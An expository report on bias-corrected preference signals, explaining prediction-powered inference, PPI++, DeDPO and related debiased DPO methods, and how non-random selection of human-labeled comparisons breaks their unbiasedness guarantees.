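# Non-random selection of human-labeled examples and the validity of bias-corrected preference signals

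## What do bias-corrected preference signals assume about the human labels?

A bias-corrected preference signal is an estimate of what people prefer, based mostly on a language model's judgments. The model judges a large set of comparisons, people judge a small part of the same set, and developers use the gap between the two on that part to correct the overall estimate. Developers like this method because human judgments cost far more than model calls. The corrected estimate is also guaranteed to be right on average, however poor the model's judgment, provided certain conditions hold. The most important condition concerns how the comparisons that people judged were chosen.

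### Comparisons, reward models and AI judges

Preference signals are built from pairwise comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response somebody preferred. Averaging many labels gives a win rate, the share of comparisons in which one system beats another. The labels also serve as training data.

To turn comparisons into scores, most work relies on the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 at

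exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. A reward model is a neural network that learns such scores from labeled comparisons. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

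Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a response's score can be written in terms of how much more probable the response is under the trained model than under the starting model. The score also includes a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. A developer can therefore fit the language model directly to the comparisons as an ordinary classification problem, which takes the labels as given, just as training a reward model does.

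An AI judge is a model that predicts which of two responses a human would prefer. Its labels can be used wherever human labels are, but its errors tend to be systematic. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four AI judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles. The longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs, and 57% once the researchers held every summary to a length budget. On the length-matched summaries, swapping the order of presentation reversed a forced verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Some of the length effect may be agreement with humans, since people also tend to rate longer summaries higher. But a verdict that changes with the order is wrong in at least one of the two orders, whichever summary people prefer.

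In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 AI judges in both display orders and added a term to the Bradley-Terry model for each judge's tendency to favor one position. Even after this correction, a judge's preferences can differ systematically from human ones.

### Why more machine labels do not help

Let θ be the true win rate of system A, meaning the share of comparisons in which people prefer it. Suppose the AI judge agrees with people on a fraction q₁ of the comparisons where people prefer A, and on a fraction q₀ of those where people prefer B. Then, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out, the judge's average settles at

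θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

If people split evenly and the judge has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, its average will approach 60% instead of the true 50%. More comparisons only narrow the interval around 60%. The paper also says that the raw average is unbiased only for a perfect judge, which is slightly too strong because the two kinds of mistake can cancel, as they would here if q₁ and q₀ were equal. But a judge with 0.8 for both would average 62% when the true win rate is 70%, so mistakes that cancel at 50% don't cancel at other win rates.

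This happens with real judges. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the raw judge average was consistently off, and GPT-4o-mini overstated the win rate of Claude 4 Opus. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini's raw labels could rank the models differently than the human votes did.

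### The prediction-powered estimate

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) keeps the machine labels and measures how far off they are. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed it for scientific measurement in general, with examples from galaxies to deforestation. For preferences, take N comparisons, all of which the AI judge has labeled. People have labeled n of them, and these form the gold subset. Write j for the judge's label and h for the human's, each equal to 1 if A wins and 0 otherwise. Then

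PPI estimate = (average of j over all N comparisons) + (average of h − j over the gold subset).

Judge error is j − h, so the second term subtracts the average judge error found in the gold subset.

In a hypothetical case, a judge prefers A in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. In a human-labeled subset of 500, people prefer A 250 times (50%) and the judge prefers A 295 times (59%). The judge's rate is nine percentage points too high on this subset, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 60 − 9 = 51%.

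The proof that the bias-corrected estimate is unbiased treats the N comparisons as fixed, along with both labels each one has or would receive. Only the selection of n comparisons for the gold subset varies between hypothetical repetitions of the study.

1. Expected PPI estimate = (average of j over all N) + (expected average of h − j in the gold subset), because the first term is the same in every repetition.
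2. = (average of j over all N) + (average of h − j over all N). **This line uses randomness:** every comparison has the same chance, n/N, of landing in the gold subset.
3. = average of h over all N, which is the true win rate.

All three lines hold whatever the quality of the judge, even if it always picks the first response or always picks the response people dislike. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, prove the same identity for a much wider class of estimates, under simple random sampling and for any fixed prediction rule. A bad rule raises the variance but does not change the expected value.

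The correction depends on line 2, which requires the average judge error in the gold subset to match, in expectation, the average over all N comparisons. This holds when every comparison has an equal chance of getting a human label. When the chances are unequal, the estimate is biased if a comparison's chance of getting a label is correlated with the judge's error on it. Collecting more labels with the same unequal chances does not remove this bias as long as the gold subset remains a small fraction of all comparisons.

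The proof also covers only the N comparisons in the pool. These are its target population, meaning the comparisons and the people judging them that the estimate is supposed to describe. For example, a random draw from last month's logs of one product supports a claim only about those logs. If people disagree about a comparison, h depends on who answered, so the choice of annotators is also part of the sampling.

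Experiments support the guarantee. In the galaxy example, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human-labeled images to reach a conclusion that took 449 without the predictions. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* reports close to nominal coverage for a tuned form of PPI on model win rates, meaning that its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as intended. In both cases, though, the researchers started from fully labeled data and drew the gold subset at random. They therefore tested the formula where its condition held by construction, which is not the case for a team using labels left over from another project.

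### What tuning changes

Plain PPI can do worse than ignoring the judge, because a noisy judge adds noise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore added a tuning parameter, λ:

PPI++ estimate = (average of h in the gold subset) + λ × (average of j over all N − average of j in the gold subset).

At λ = 0 this is the plain human average, and at λ = 1 it is PPI. (The original formula averages the judge's scores over the unlabeled comparisons only, which makes little difference when they far outnumber the gold subset.) The λ that minimizes variance is close to the covariance of h and j divided by the variance of j, so it shrinks toward zero as the judge becomes uninformative.

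In the invented case, suppose the judge and the humans both chose A on 220 of the 500 gold comparisons. The best λ is then about 0.6, and the estimate is 50 + 0.6 × (60 − 59) = 50.6%. The standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for plain PPI and 2.2 for the human labels alone.

The judge therefore reduces the number of human labels needed. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) calculate this saving for comparisons of translation systems in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*. When unlabeled items far outnumber labeled ones, the fraction of human labels saved is about the squared correlation between the human and automatic scores. In the invented case, the correlation is 0.59, which saves roughly a third of the labels. Because the correlation is squared, a metric that is negatively correlated with human scores can also save labels. On 16,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons,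 *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) found that PPI++ raised the effective number of human labels by 20% to 35%, depending on the judge. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) derives much the same estimator using control variates, a standard method for reducing noise in simulations by adding a quantity that has a known average of zero and is correlated with the noise.

That description also shows where tuning stops. The bracket in the PPI++ formula averages zero only if the gold subset is a random sample. Suppose it is not. Let Dₕ be the amount by which the average human label in the gold subset exceeds, in expectation, the average over all N comparisons, and let Dⱼ be the same gap for the judge's labels. The expected error of the estimate is then

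Dₕ − λDⱼ.

Suppose the gold subset overstates the preference for A by six points on human labels and by two on judge labels. The error is 6 points at λ = 0, 4.8 at λ = 0.6 and 4 at λ = 1. It would be zero at λ = 3, but finding that value requires Dₕ, which depends on human labels that nobody collected. The tuning rule uses only variances and covariances. It narrows the interval, which doesn't help if the interval is centered on the wrong value.

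If a comparison's chance of a human label depends only on the judge's verdict, an analyst can make the two gaps cancel in large samples by setting λ to the slope of h on j within the gold subset. In effect, this adjusts for one recorded feature, the verdict, so it doesn't correct for selection on anything else.

### How labels go missing

Statisticians treat unlabeled comparisons as a missing-data problem. They classify the ways a gold subset can arise based on the labeling probability, or propensity, which is the chance that a given comparison receives a human label.

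Labels are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the probability that a comparison gets a human label doesn't depend on the comparison. This holds, for example, when a script randomly draws 500 ID numbers from the pool and every comparison drawn gets a label. Plain PPI assumes MCAR. The proof for a win rate needs only that labeling be unrelated to judge error, but that would be hard to establish without a random draw.

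Human labels are missing at random (MAR) when the probability of labeling a comparison depends only on recorded features, and not on the human judgment once those features are known. Despite the name, the labeled sample as a whole need not look random. A team might send one coding comparison in ten to annotators and one chat comparison in a hundred, drawing at random within each group. If the judge errs more on code, its average error is higher in the human-labeled subset than across all comparisons, so plain prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts too much. Because the team knows the labeling probabilities, inverse probability weighting (IPW) can correct this. It weights each labeled comparison by one over its labeling probability, so a coding comparison counts for 10 and a chat comparison for 100.

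Missing not at random (MNAR) is the problematic case, where the probability that an example gets labeled depends on the human judgment itself, even after accounting for everything recorded. For example, if annotators skip comparisons they can't decide, the remaining labels lean toward clear preferences, and the log doesn't show which of the skipped comparisons were close. Using only the human labels doesn't solve the problem. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) made labeling depend on the outcome in a housing-price dataset, and every method they tried gave biased estimates, including the one that used only the labeled cases.

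Overlap, or positivity, is a separate requirement that every kind of comparison in the target population have a labeling probability above zero. A company with no Swahili-speaking annotators has no Swahili comparisons in its gold subset. Its labeling rule may be fully documented, and the labels therefore missing at random (MAR), but there are no labeled Swahili comparisons to upweight. The company then has to assume how large the judge's error is in Swahili.

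Under MAR with overlap, some relatives of PPI are doubly robust, which means they are consistent if either the labeling probabilities or the predictions of human labels are right. Song and colleagues explain that standard PPI has a similar formula but is not doubly robust, because it uses a single constant, the labeled fraction, as every example's labeling probability. If the true probability varies with the features, that constant is wrong, and there is no reason to think an off-the-shelf judge's predictions are right.

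An analyst also cannot determine from the data which case applies. Comparing prompt lengths, topics or judge scores between the labeled and unlabeled comparisons can reveal a large difference, which is good evidence against MCAR. A close match is much weaker evidence for MCAR, because detecting MNAR would require the missing human labels. Song and colleagues advise relying on study design and knowledge of how the data were collected, and I see no alternative.

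### A judge that has already seen the answers

Random sampling is not enough, because the proof also requires the judge's labels to be fixed before the gold subset is drawn. Fitting the judge on the gold labels violates this assumption. If the judge has memorized them, h − j is zero on every gold example, so the correction is zero and the "corrected" estimate is the raw judge average, including its errors. With milder overlap, the judge is still more accurate on the gold subset than elsewhere, so the correction is too small and the interval too narrow.

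Song and colleagues measured this on the housing data, using a model to predict prices and constructing intervals meant to have 90% coverage. They trained the model on 1,000 outside examples plus the same 1,000 labeled examples they later used for the correction. Coverage fell to between 47% and 54% for three of the four regression coefficients and was 88% for the fourth. When they used 23,000 outside examples instead, the overlap was a smaller share of the training data and coverage was back above 90%. Keeping the training and correction sets separate gave roughly the intended coverage throughout.

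Researchers can easily fit an AI judge to the same gold labels they use to measure its error and not notice. Fine-tuning on those labels is the obvious way, but rewriting the judge's prompt until it agrees with them also counts as fitting, as does trying five judges and keeping the one that matches best. The usual remedy is cross-fitting, which splits the gold subset into parts, fits the judge on all but one, measures its error on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. Lee and Kim also give a variance correction that avoids the splitting, but they derive it for averages and for linear smoothers, a simple class of predictors that doesn't include fine-tuned language models.

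### The survey-sampling origins

Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, argues that for a population mean PPI is algebraically identical to the difference estimator, which Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. PPI++ is the generalized regression estimator from the same literature, with λ as the regression coefficient. Survey statisticians had auxiliary information on everyone in a population, from a census or administrative records, but true outcomes only for a sample. They predicted the outcome for everyone, then corrected the estimate by the sample's average residual. PPI uses an AI judge in place of their prediction model, and the formulas match term by term.

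Mozer writes that the PPI literature does not fully acknowledge this. That criticism is a little harsh regarding the name, since the original PPI paper calls its mean estimator the difference estimator. Her stronger point is that the machine-learning presentation lost the survey literature's emphasis on sampling design. The machine-learning presentation assumes that labeled and unlabeled data are independent draws from one distribution. It states that assumption once, in the setup, and advertises validity regardless of the model's quality. In the survey presentation, the population and its outcomes are fixed, and all the randomness comes from the sampling design, the procedure that decided which units to measure. The prediction model only assists, and it can be wrong without harming validity because validity depends on the design.

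A better judge makes a corrected win rate more precise, but it does not replace random selection of the human-labeled examples. Researchers can document the pool they drew from, the selection probabilities, and who answered. Mozer asks researchers to report such design assumptions as explicitly as they report their models. A gold subset assembled from whatever labels were available has no sampling design to report, so the guarantee has no basis.

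Her paper also identifies a failure that random sampling does not prevent. Suppose a team compares two models, A and B, each against the same baseline. The judge overrates A by eight points, perhaps because A writes at length, and overrates B by two. The team pools its gold labels, half from each model, and subtracts the average error of five points from both win rates. A's lead over B is still six points too large, and more labels won't change that, because subtracting the same amount from both win rates leaves the difference between them unchanged. The team can remove the problem by estimating the judge's error separately for each model, a routine approach in survey statistics, though each correction will be noisier.

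The correction also assumes that the judge stays the same over time, but providers update their models without notice. If one version of the judge labeled the gold subset and a later version labeled the rest, the correction measures the errors of the earlier version, which did not produce most of the labels.

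## How is the correction built into preference training?

A developer can use a corrected win rate to compare two finished models, but training a model requires a loss, a number measuring how badly the model's predictions fit the labels. An optimizer lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. Several research groups have therefore corrected the average loss instead of the average label. The judge must still err on the gold subset, on average, as it does on the other comparisons.

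### From a corrected average to a corrected loss

DPO treats each comparison as a classification problem. Let p be the probability, according to the model in training, that response A wins, and let t be the label. The loss on that comparison is

ℓ(p, t) = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p).

Naive mixing trains on the human label where there is one and on the judge's label everywhere else. Suppose people split evenly between responses A and B on some kind of comparison, while the judge gives A a 70% chance of being preferred. If the human-labeled and judge-labeled groups get equal weight in the loss, the model learns a 60% chance for A. More data of both kinds only brings its estimate closer to 60%.

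Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, proposed a fix for image classifiers that learn partly from another model's labels. In this report's notation, with j for the judge's label and h for the human's, it is

corrected loss = (average of ℓ(p, j) over all N comparisons) + (average of ℓ(p, h) − ℓ(p, j) over the gold subset).

This is PPI with losses in place of labels. If the loss is squared error and the model learns only one number, the number that minimizes the corrected loss is the PPI estimate.

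Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied this loss to preference training in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* and called the result DeDPO. They work with diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in steps. In these models, p depends on how much the trained model improves on the starting model at removing noise from each of the two images. The correction works the same way for text because it only changes the labels.

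The proof for PPI also applies here. If the gold subset is drawn at random, then for any fixed model weights, the expected corrected loss equals the loss that human labels on all N comparisons would give. Training chooses the weights using the labels in the corrected loss, so the final model can still overfit them, as in any other training run.

### What happens to a single label

Pham and colleagues also show that the corrected loss is an ordinary DPO loss with altered labels. The derivation takes two steps.

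1. An average over the n gold comparisons equals an average over all N in which each gold comparison counts N/n times and the others count zero.
2. The loss ℓ(p, t) is linear in t, so the three loss terms on a gold comparison combine into one loss with a single new label.

The new label is

- j, for a comparison without a human label;
- j + (N/n)(h − j), for a comparison in the gold subset.

In the main experiments, people labeled 1,250 of 5,000 pairs, so N/n = 4. If the judge's label is 0.7 and the human's is 0, the new label is 0.7 + 4 × (0 − 0.7) = −2.1. If the human's label is 1, the new label is 1.9. Neither is a possible probability, but the new labels average out correctly. For example, there might be eight pairs with a judge label of 0.7 on which people would split evenly. If people label two of them, one each way, the eight labels are 1.9, −2.1 and six of 0.7, which average exactly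 0.5.

The averaging only works if the model treats the eight pairs alike. A pair with a label of −2.1 has no best prediction on its own, because the loss keeps falling as p approaches zero. It also produces a larger gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to the log-odds is p − t, so at p = 0.7 it is 2.8, compared with 0.7 for an ordinary label of 0. A large network that can tell the pairs apart might fit the extreme labels individually.

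This may be why Zhu and colleagues found that minimizing the corrected loss directly with stochastic gradient descent could be unstable, so they phased the correction in during training. With 20% of the images labeled, this approach beat naive mixing by about 5.5 percentage points of accuracy on a 100-class image dataset. On a driving dataset, it did better than naive mixing when labels were scarce but slightly worse with a quarter of the labels.

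Pham and colleagues instead fill each training batch with equal numbers of gold and judge-labeled pairs, which lowers the factor from 4 to 2. The new label in the example becomes −0.7 rather than −2.1, and each gold pair appears three times as often as a judge-labeled one. This leaves the expected loss unchanged only if the split is random. Otherwise, even if the judge makes no errors, the loss is averaged over a population in which half the pairs come from the gold subset.

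### The constant labeling probability

The factor N/n is the reciprocal of n/N, the share of comparisons with a human label. Like plain PPI, DeDPO therefore uses a single labeling probability, here 0.25, for every comparison.

Suppose instead that annotators saw half of the pairs of one kind and a tenth of another. For both kinds, let the judge's label be 0.7 and the human average 0.5, so the average label in training should be 0.5. DeDPO applies twice the needed correction to the first kind, giving an average of 0.3, and 40% of it to the second, giving 0.62. The model therefore learns opposite preferences about the two kinds, even though the judge is equally biased on both.

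Pham and colleagues state their main theorem for the general case, in which the labeling probability may vary with the prompt and the images. They bound the squared error of the learned log-odds by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, with a constant that grows as the smallest labeling probability falls. The second is proportional to the squared error in the inverse labeling probabilities times the squared error of the judge, so it is zero if either the probabilities or the judge is exactly right. DeDPO is doubly robust in this sense. When the researchers draw the gold subset at random, they know the labeling probability, so the second term is zero however inaccurate the judge is.

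The theorem assumes that labels are missing at random given the prompt and images, and that every pair's probability of being labeled is above some minimum. It also requires the judge and any estimate of the labeling probabilities to come from separate data. The experiments use a constant factor, although the theorem allows labeling probabilities to vary across pairs. A team with uneven labeling would have to replace that constant with recorded or estimated probabilities.

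Zhu and colleagues call their basic loss appropriate only when labeled and unlabeled inputs have the same distribution, and they give a weighted version for when the distributions differ. The ratio in their printed condition is inverted. Each labeled example should be weighted by its density in the unlabeled data divided by its density in the labeled data. They leave practical algorithms for mismatched data to future work.

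### How well DeDPO works

Pham and colleagues took 5,000 image pairs from each of two human preference datasets, Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2. Pick-a-Pic comes from users of a public web application, and HPDv2 is more curated. They first filtered both pools with PickScore, a model that predicts which image people will choose. They then kept the human labels on a random quarter of each pool and replaced the rest with labels from Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. Its labels matched the human labels on about 83% of the Pick-a-Pic pairs and 93% of the HPDv2 pairs.

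They trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, and scored new images for 1,632 test prompts. These are the average PickScores, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.01 to 0.02:

| Data and generator | 1,250 human labels only | Naive mixing | DeDPO | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, SD 1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| Pick-a-Pic, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
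| HPDv2, SD 1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.71 | 21.61 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

On Pick-a-Pic, DeDPO with a quarter of the human labels roughly matches training on all of them. In the first row, naive mixing does worse than discarding the judge's labels. On HPDv2, the gains over naive mixing are too small to mean much, as one would expect when the judge's labels have less bias to correct. A second automatic metric, HPSv3, gives similar results. On a third, ImageReward, DeDPO ranked first among the five training methods for 2 to 3 percentage points more of the prompts than naive mixing did.

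The human evaluation is more informative than the PickScore results, because PickScore was also used to filter the pool. About 20 raters judged around 800 image pairs per comparison, without knowing which model had produced which image. Excluding ties, they preferred DeDPO to naive mixing 57.3% of the time for visual quality (95% interval 53.7 to 60.8) and 54.1% of the time overall (50.4 to 57.7). They preferred it 53.4% of the time for following the prompt, but that interval includes 50%, and almost half of those judgments were ties. The raters also slightly preferred the model trained on all 5,000 human labels to DeDPO, by 54.0% to 46.0% overall. The correction thus recovers part of the benefit of the extra human labels, but less than the PickScores suggest.

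The researchers drew the gold subset at random from the 5,000 pairs, which guaranteed the condition for most of these results, as in the earlier PPI experiments. In one test, however, Pham and colleagues kept the 1,250 human labels fixed and enlarged the judge-labeled pool with pairs that PickScore had ranked lower. Those pairs had no chance of entering the human-labeled subset, so overlap failed. DeDPO improved slightly up to 38,800 judge-labeled pairs and was worse at 98,800, though it declined less than naive mixing. Training on human labels for every pair also got worse as the pool grew, so the poor quality of the added pairs explains at least part of the decline.

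### When the judge learns from the gold labels

Pham and colleagues also tried self-training, in which the image generator being trained supplies the missing labels. Because the generator is also learning from the gold labels, its judgments are no longer independent of them, and the correction shrinks.

The results fit this account. On Pick-a-Pic with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the correction raised the PickScore by 0.20 when Qwen2.5-VL was the judge, but by only 0.05, from 21.79 to 21.84, under self-training. The smaller gain may instead be due to the accuracy of the self-trained labels, which by the end of training agreed with people on 95% of the unlabeled pairs and left little to correct. With an outside judge that had 93% agreement, the correction added just 0.02 on HPDv2 with the same generator. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

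Cross-fitting avoids the problem for estimates. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a cross-fitted correction is exactly unbiased whatever algorithm fits the predictor. Once the predictor is fixed, the held-out labels are still a fresh sample from their original distribution, so the proof for a fixed judge applies to each held-out part. The result requires that the weights on the labeled examples be known and that the labeled and unlabeled samples be independent.

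One test of cross-fitting resampled data from a cash-transfer trial, labeling 10% of each arm at random. Cross-fitted predictions cut the variance by 15% to 46% across fourteen outcomes, and intervals with 95% nominal coverage contained the benchmark 94.7% of the time on average. The alternative is to set some gold labels aside for training the judge and never use them for correction. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, found that reusing all the labels in rotation was consistently more powerful. The drawback for preference training is having to fit several judges instead of one, which matters more when the judge is a large language model than when it is a regression.

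### Human labels from another dataset

DeDPO assumes one pool of comparisons, some of which people labeled. Many teams instead have an older set of human-labeled comparisons, with responses from whatever models were available then, and a new set with responses from the model they are about to train. A judge's average error may differ between the two sets.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, propose two methods for this case. Debiased DPO (DB-DPO) uses the loss

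(average of ℓ(p, j) over the AI-labeled comparisons) + (average of w × [ℓ(p, h) − ℓ(p, j)] over the gold subset).

The bracket is the same residual as in DeDPO. The weight w is a density ratio. For each of the two responses, the probability that the new generator would produce it from the prompt is divided by the probability that the old generator would, and w is the product of the two results. If the new generator is twice as likely as the old one to write response A and equally likely to write response B, the comparison counts double.

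Their other method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model. It builds on identity preference optimization (IPO), which directly maximizes the probability that people prefer the trained model's response to one from a fixed reference model, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The model and the reference model answer a fresh batch of prompts, and the judge estimates how often the model's answer wins.
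2. On the gold comparisons, the method measures the judge error. It weights each comparison by how likely the current model and the reference model are to produce those two responses, relative to the generator that actually did.
3. It subtracts this weighted error and the penalty, and updates the model to increase the result.

The weights in DIPO therefore change as the model changes, while those in DB-DPO stay fixed. A variant, DIPO+, adds a term based only on the human labels.

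In practice the old generator's probabilities are often unknown. Xia and colleagues estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell responses in the human-labeled dataset from the new model's responses to the same prompts. They split the prompts in half so that the classifier never scores a pair it was trained on. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that the correction is exact for any predictor when the weights are known, but an error in the weights generally leaves a bias that also depends on the predictor's error. Similarly, the bound for DB-DPO multiplies the error in the ratio by the square root of the rate at which judge and human disagree, so an error in the ratio matters less when they disagree less often.

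### Which selection the density ratio handles

The density ratio corrects for one kind of selection, in which different generators produced the responses in the two datasets, provided the old generator could have produced any response the new one does. This includes a rule that makes long responses rarer in the human-labeled set, if it is applied to each response separately, because such a rule has the same effect as using a different generator.

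The ratio compares responses given the prompt, so it does not correct for how the prompts were chosen. Xia and colleagues assume that both datasets draw prompts from the same distribution. If a team sent mostly coding prompts to its annotators and the same model answered everything, every weight is 1 and coding stays overrepresented. A second ratio for the prompts could fix this, but neither method includes one.

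Multiplying two separate response ratios also does not correct for choosing comparisons by difficulty. Suppose half of all responses are good and half are bad, whichever generator wrote them. Half of all random pairs then consist of one good and one bad response. If annotators label only close calls, they see only good-good and bad-bad pairs, but half of the individual responses they see are still good and half are bad. The ratio for every response is therefore 1, so every weight is 1, and the weighting does not correct for the missing mixed pairs, which make up half of the target population. Selection by difficulty depends on the two responses jointly, so a product of separate ratios cannot represent it.

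Selection that depends on the human's answer is even harder to correct, because the weight depends only on the prompt and the responses. Two comparisons with identical text get the same weight even if annotators submitted an answer only when they liked response A.

In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) call their method "doubly robust" because it remains consistent if either its model of human preferences or its reference policy (the distribution that generated the responses) is correct. This does not protect against selective labeling, because every comparison in their setup already has a human label.

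### How well DB-DPO and DIPO work

Xia and colleagues ran three text experiments without collecting new human labels. A sentiment classifier supplied the "human" labels for completing movie reviews with positive sentiment, and the Anthropic model Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for summarizing forum posts and answering single questions. A model can label as many comparisons as the experiment needs, but the results show that one model's preferences can be recovered from another's.

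Each judge had a built-in bias. The sentiment judge picked the first-listed review when its scores for the two were close. The summarization judge favored the longer summary if the lengths differed by more than 4.5 words, and the dialogue judge favored responses that were much more probable under its own model. The judges agreed with the target labels 63% to 67% of the time. By default, 20% of the comparisons had target labels.

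The table shows win rates in percent, against the starting model's continuations for sentiment and against dataset responses for the other two. The second figure in the last two columns comes from GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model that was not used in training.

| Method | Sentiment | Summaries (Haiku / GPT) | Dialogue (Haiku / GPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, naive mixing | 83.1 | 71.8 / 71.9 | 57.0 / 53.8 |
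| DB-DPO | 86.8 | 74.6 / 74.1 | 59.7 / 55.4 |
| DPO, all target labels | 89.9 | 81.6 / 77.2 | 64.5 / 58.9 |
| IPO, naive mixing | 70.2 | 65.6 / 67.7 | 58.8 / 54.7 |
| DIPO | 73.5 | 69.8 / 67.0 | 60.6 / 57.1 |
| DIPO+ | 86.8 | 75.8 / 72.2 | 62.7 / 57.6 |
| IPO, all target labels | 89.5 | 78.3 / 77.2 | 63.6 / 59.1 |

The 95% intervals are about ±1 point for sentiment and summaries and ±2 for dialogue. They reflect only the choice of test prompts, since each row comes from a single training run. DB-DPO beats naive mixing in every comparison, though the intervals overlap in dialogue. Judged by the labels it was trained to match, DB-DPO closes about 55% of the gap to full target labels on sentiment, 29% on summaries and 35% on dialogue. DIPO's gains are less consistent. GPT-6 Luna rated DIPO's summaries slightly below those of plain IPO, and five points below with 30% target labels.

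DIPO+ looks much better than DIPO, but some of the gain may come from a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the added term, at its default setting, also halves this penalty.

The sentiment experiment also selects examples in a way that the density ratio doesn't account for. To build the target-labeled pairs, the researchers grouped reviews with the same opening words and repeatedly paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, stopping when the log-odds differed by less than 2. The same classifier supplied both the scores and the labels. The gold subset therefore contains only clear cases, but the judge's built-in bias applies to pairs it rates as close, so the measured judge error is probably too small. DB-DPO still gained 3.7 points, which suggests that a correction in the right direction can help even when its size is wrong.

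### What the density ratio added

To isolate the ratio, Xia and colleagues repeated the summarization runs with the fitted ratio set to 1. These are the win rates according to Haiku and GPT-6 Luna:

| Method | Ratio set to 1 (Haiku / GPT) | Fitted ratio (Haiku / GPT) |
|---|---|---|
| DB-DPO | 74.0 / 73.6 | 74.6 / 74.1 |
| DIPO | 68.8 / 65.2 | 69.8 / 67.0 |
| DIPO+ | 74.6 / 71.6 | 75.8 / 72.2 |

The fitted ratio does better in all six comparisons, but most of the differences are about the size of the uncertainty or smaller. Without the ratio, DB-DPO keeps roughly three quarters of its gain over naive mixing, so most of the benefit comes from the residual.

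The experiment was a weak test of the ratio, though, because the researchers clipped the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25. A comparison that should count ten times as much as average counts only 1.25 times as much. The theory assumes unclipped weights. Clipping keeps a few comparisons from dominating the loss, but it restores some of the bias the ratio was meant to remove.

They varied the clipping range for DIPO and DIPO+ on the same task:

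| Clipping range | DIPO (Haiku / GPT) | DIPO+ (Haiku / GPT) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.11 | 70.1 / 66.9 | 74.7 / 71.8 |
| 0.8 to 1.25 | 69.8 / 67.0 | 75.8 / 72.2 |
| 0.7 to 1.43 | 68.8 / 65.4 | 74.5 / 71.6 |

Widening the clipping range from the default brings the weights closer to the theory, but it lowered every win rate by 0.6 to 1.6 points. For DIPO, the widest range did about as well as setting the fitted ratio to 1. One plausible reason is noise. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a model that is 1% more likely to choose each of 100 tokens is 2.7 times as likely to produce the whole response, which is far outside any of these ranges. In DIPO, the human correction also influences training only through how the weights change with the model, and under ordinary clipping a weight that has hit its limit no longer changes.

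These experiments don't show how tightly a team should clip when its old and new responses differ a lot. With tight clipping, the correction mostly reflects the judge's errors on the old responses, while with loose clipping it may be too noisy to help. The experiments also used the same prompts for both sources, as the theory requires. Xia and colleagues leave to future work human-labeled comparisons that were not obtained independently of one another, and active collection, in which earlier results determine what people label next.

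## How wrong does the correction become when labels are not a random sample?

When the gold subset is not a random sample, the corrected estimate can be further from the truth than the judge's raw average, or it can be exactly right. An identity from survey statistics gives the size of the error in either case.

### The error as a correlation

Write e = j − h for judge error on one comparison. The PPI estimate subtracts the average of e in the gold subset, whereas getting from the judge's average to the true win rate requires subtracting the average of e over all N comparisons. So

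PPI estimate − true win rate = −(average of e in the gold subset − average of e over all N).

Rewriting the bracket takes three steps. Let R be 1 for a comparison with a human label and 0 otherwise, and let p = n/N be the share of comparisons that have one.

1. The average of e in the gold subset equals (average of R × e over all N) / p.
2. Subtracting the overall average of e leaves (average of R × e − p × average of e) / p. Since p is the average of R, the numerator is the covariance of R and e.
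3. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(p(1 − p)).

Writing ρ for the correlation between R and e, and σ for the standard deviation of e, the bracket is therefore

ρ × √((1 − p)/p) × σ.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave this identity for survey averages, such as the share of respondents who back a candidate, and named ρ the data defect correlation. The covariance form dates to Hartley and Ross (1954). Meng (2022), in *Comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"*, applied the identity to residuals (outcomes minus predictions), which is the PPI case up to sign.

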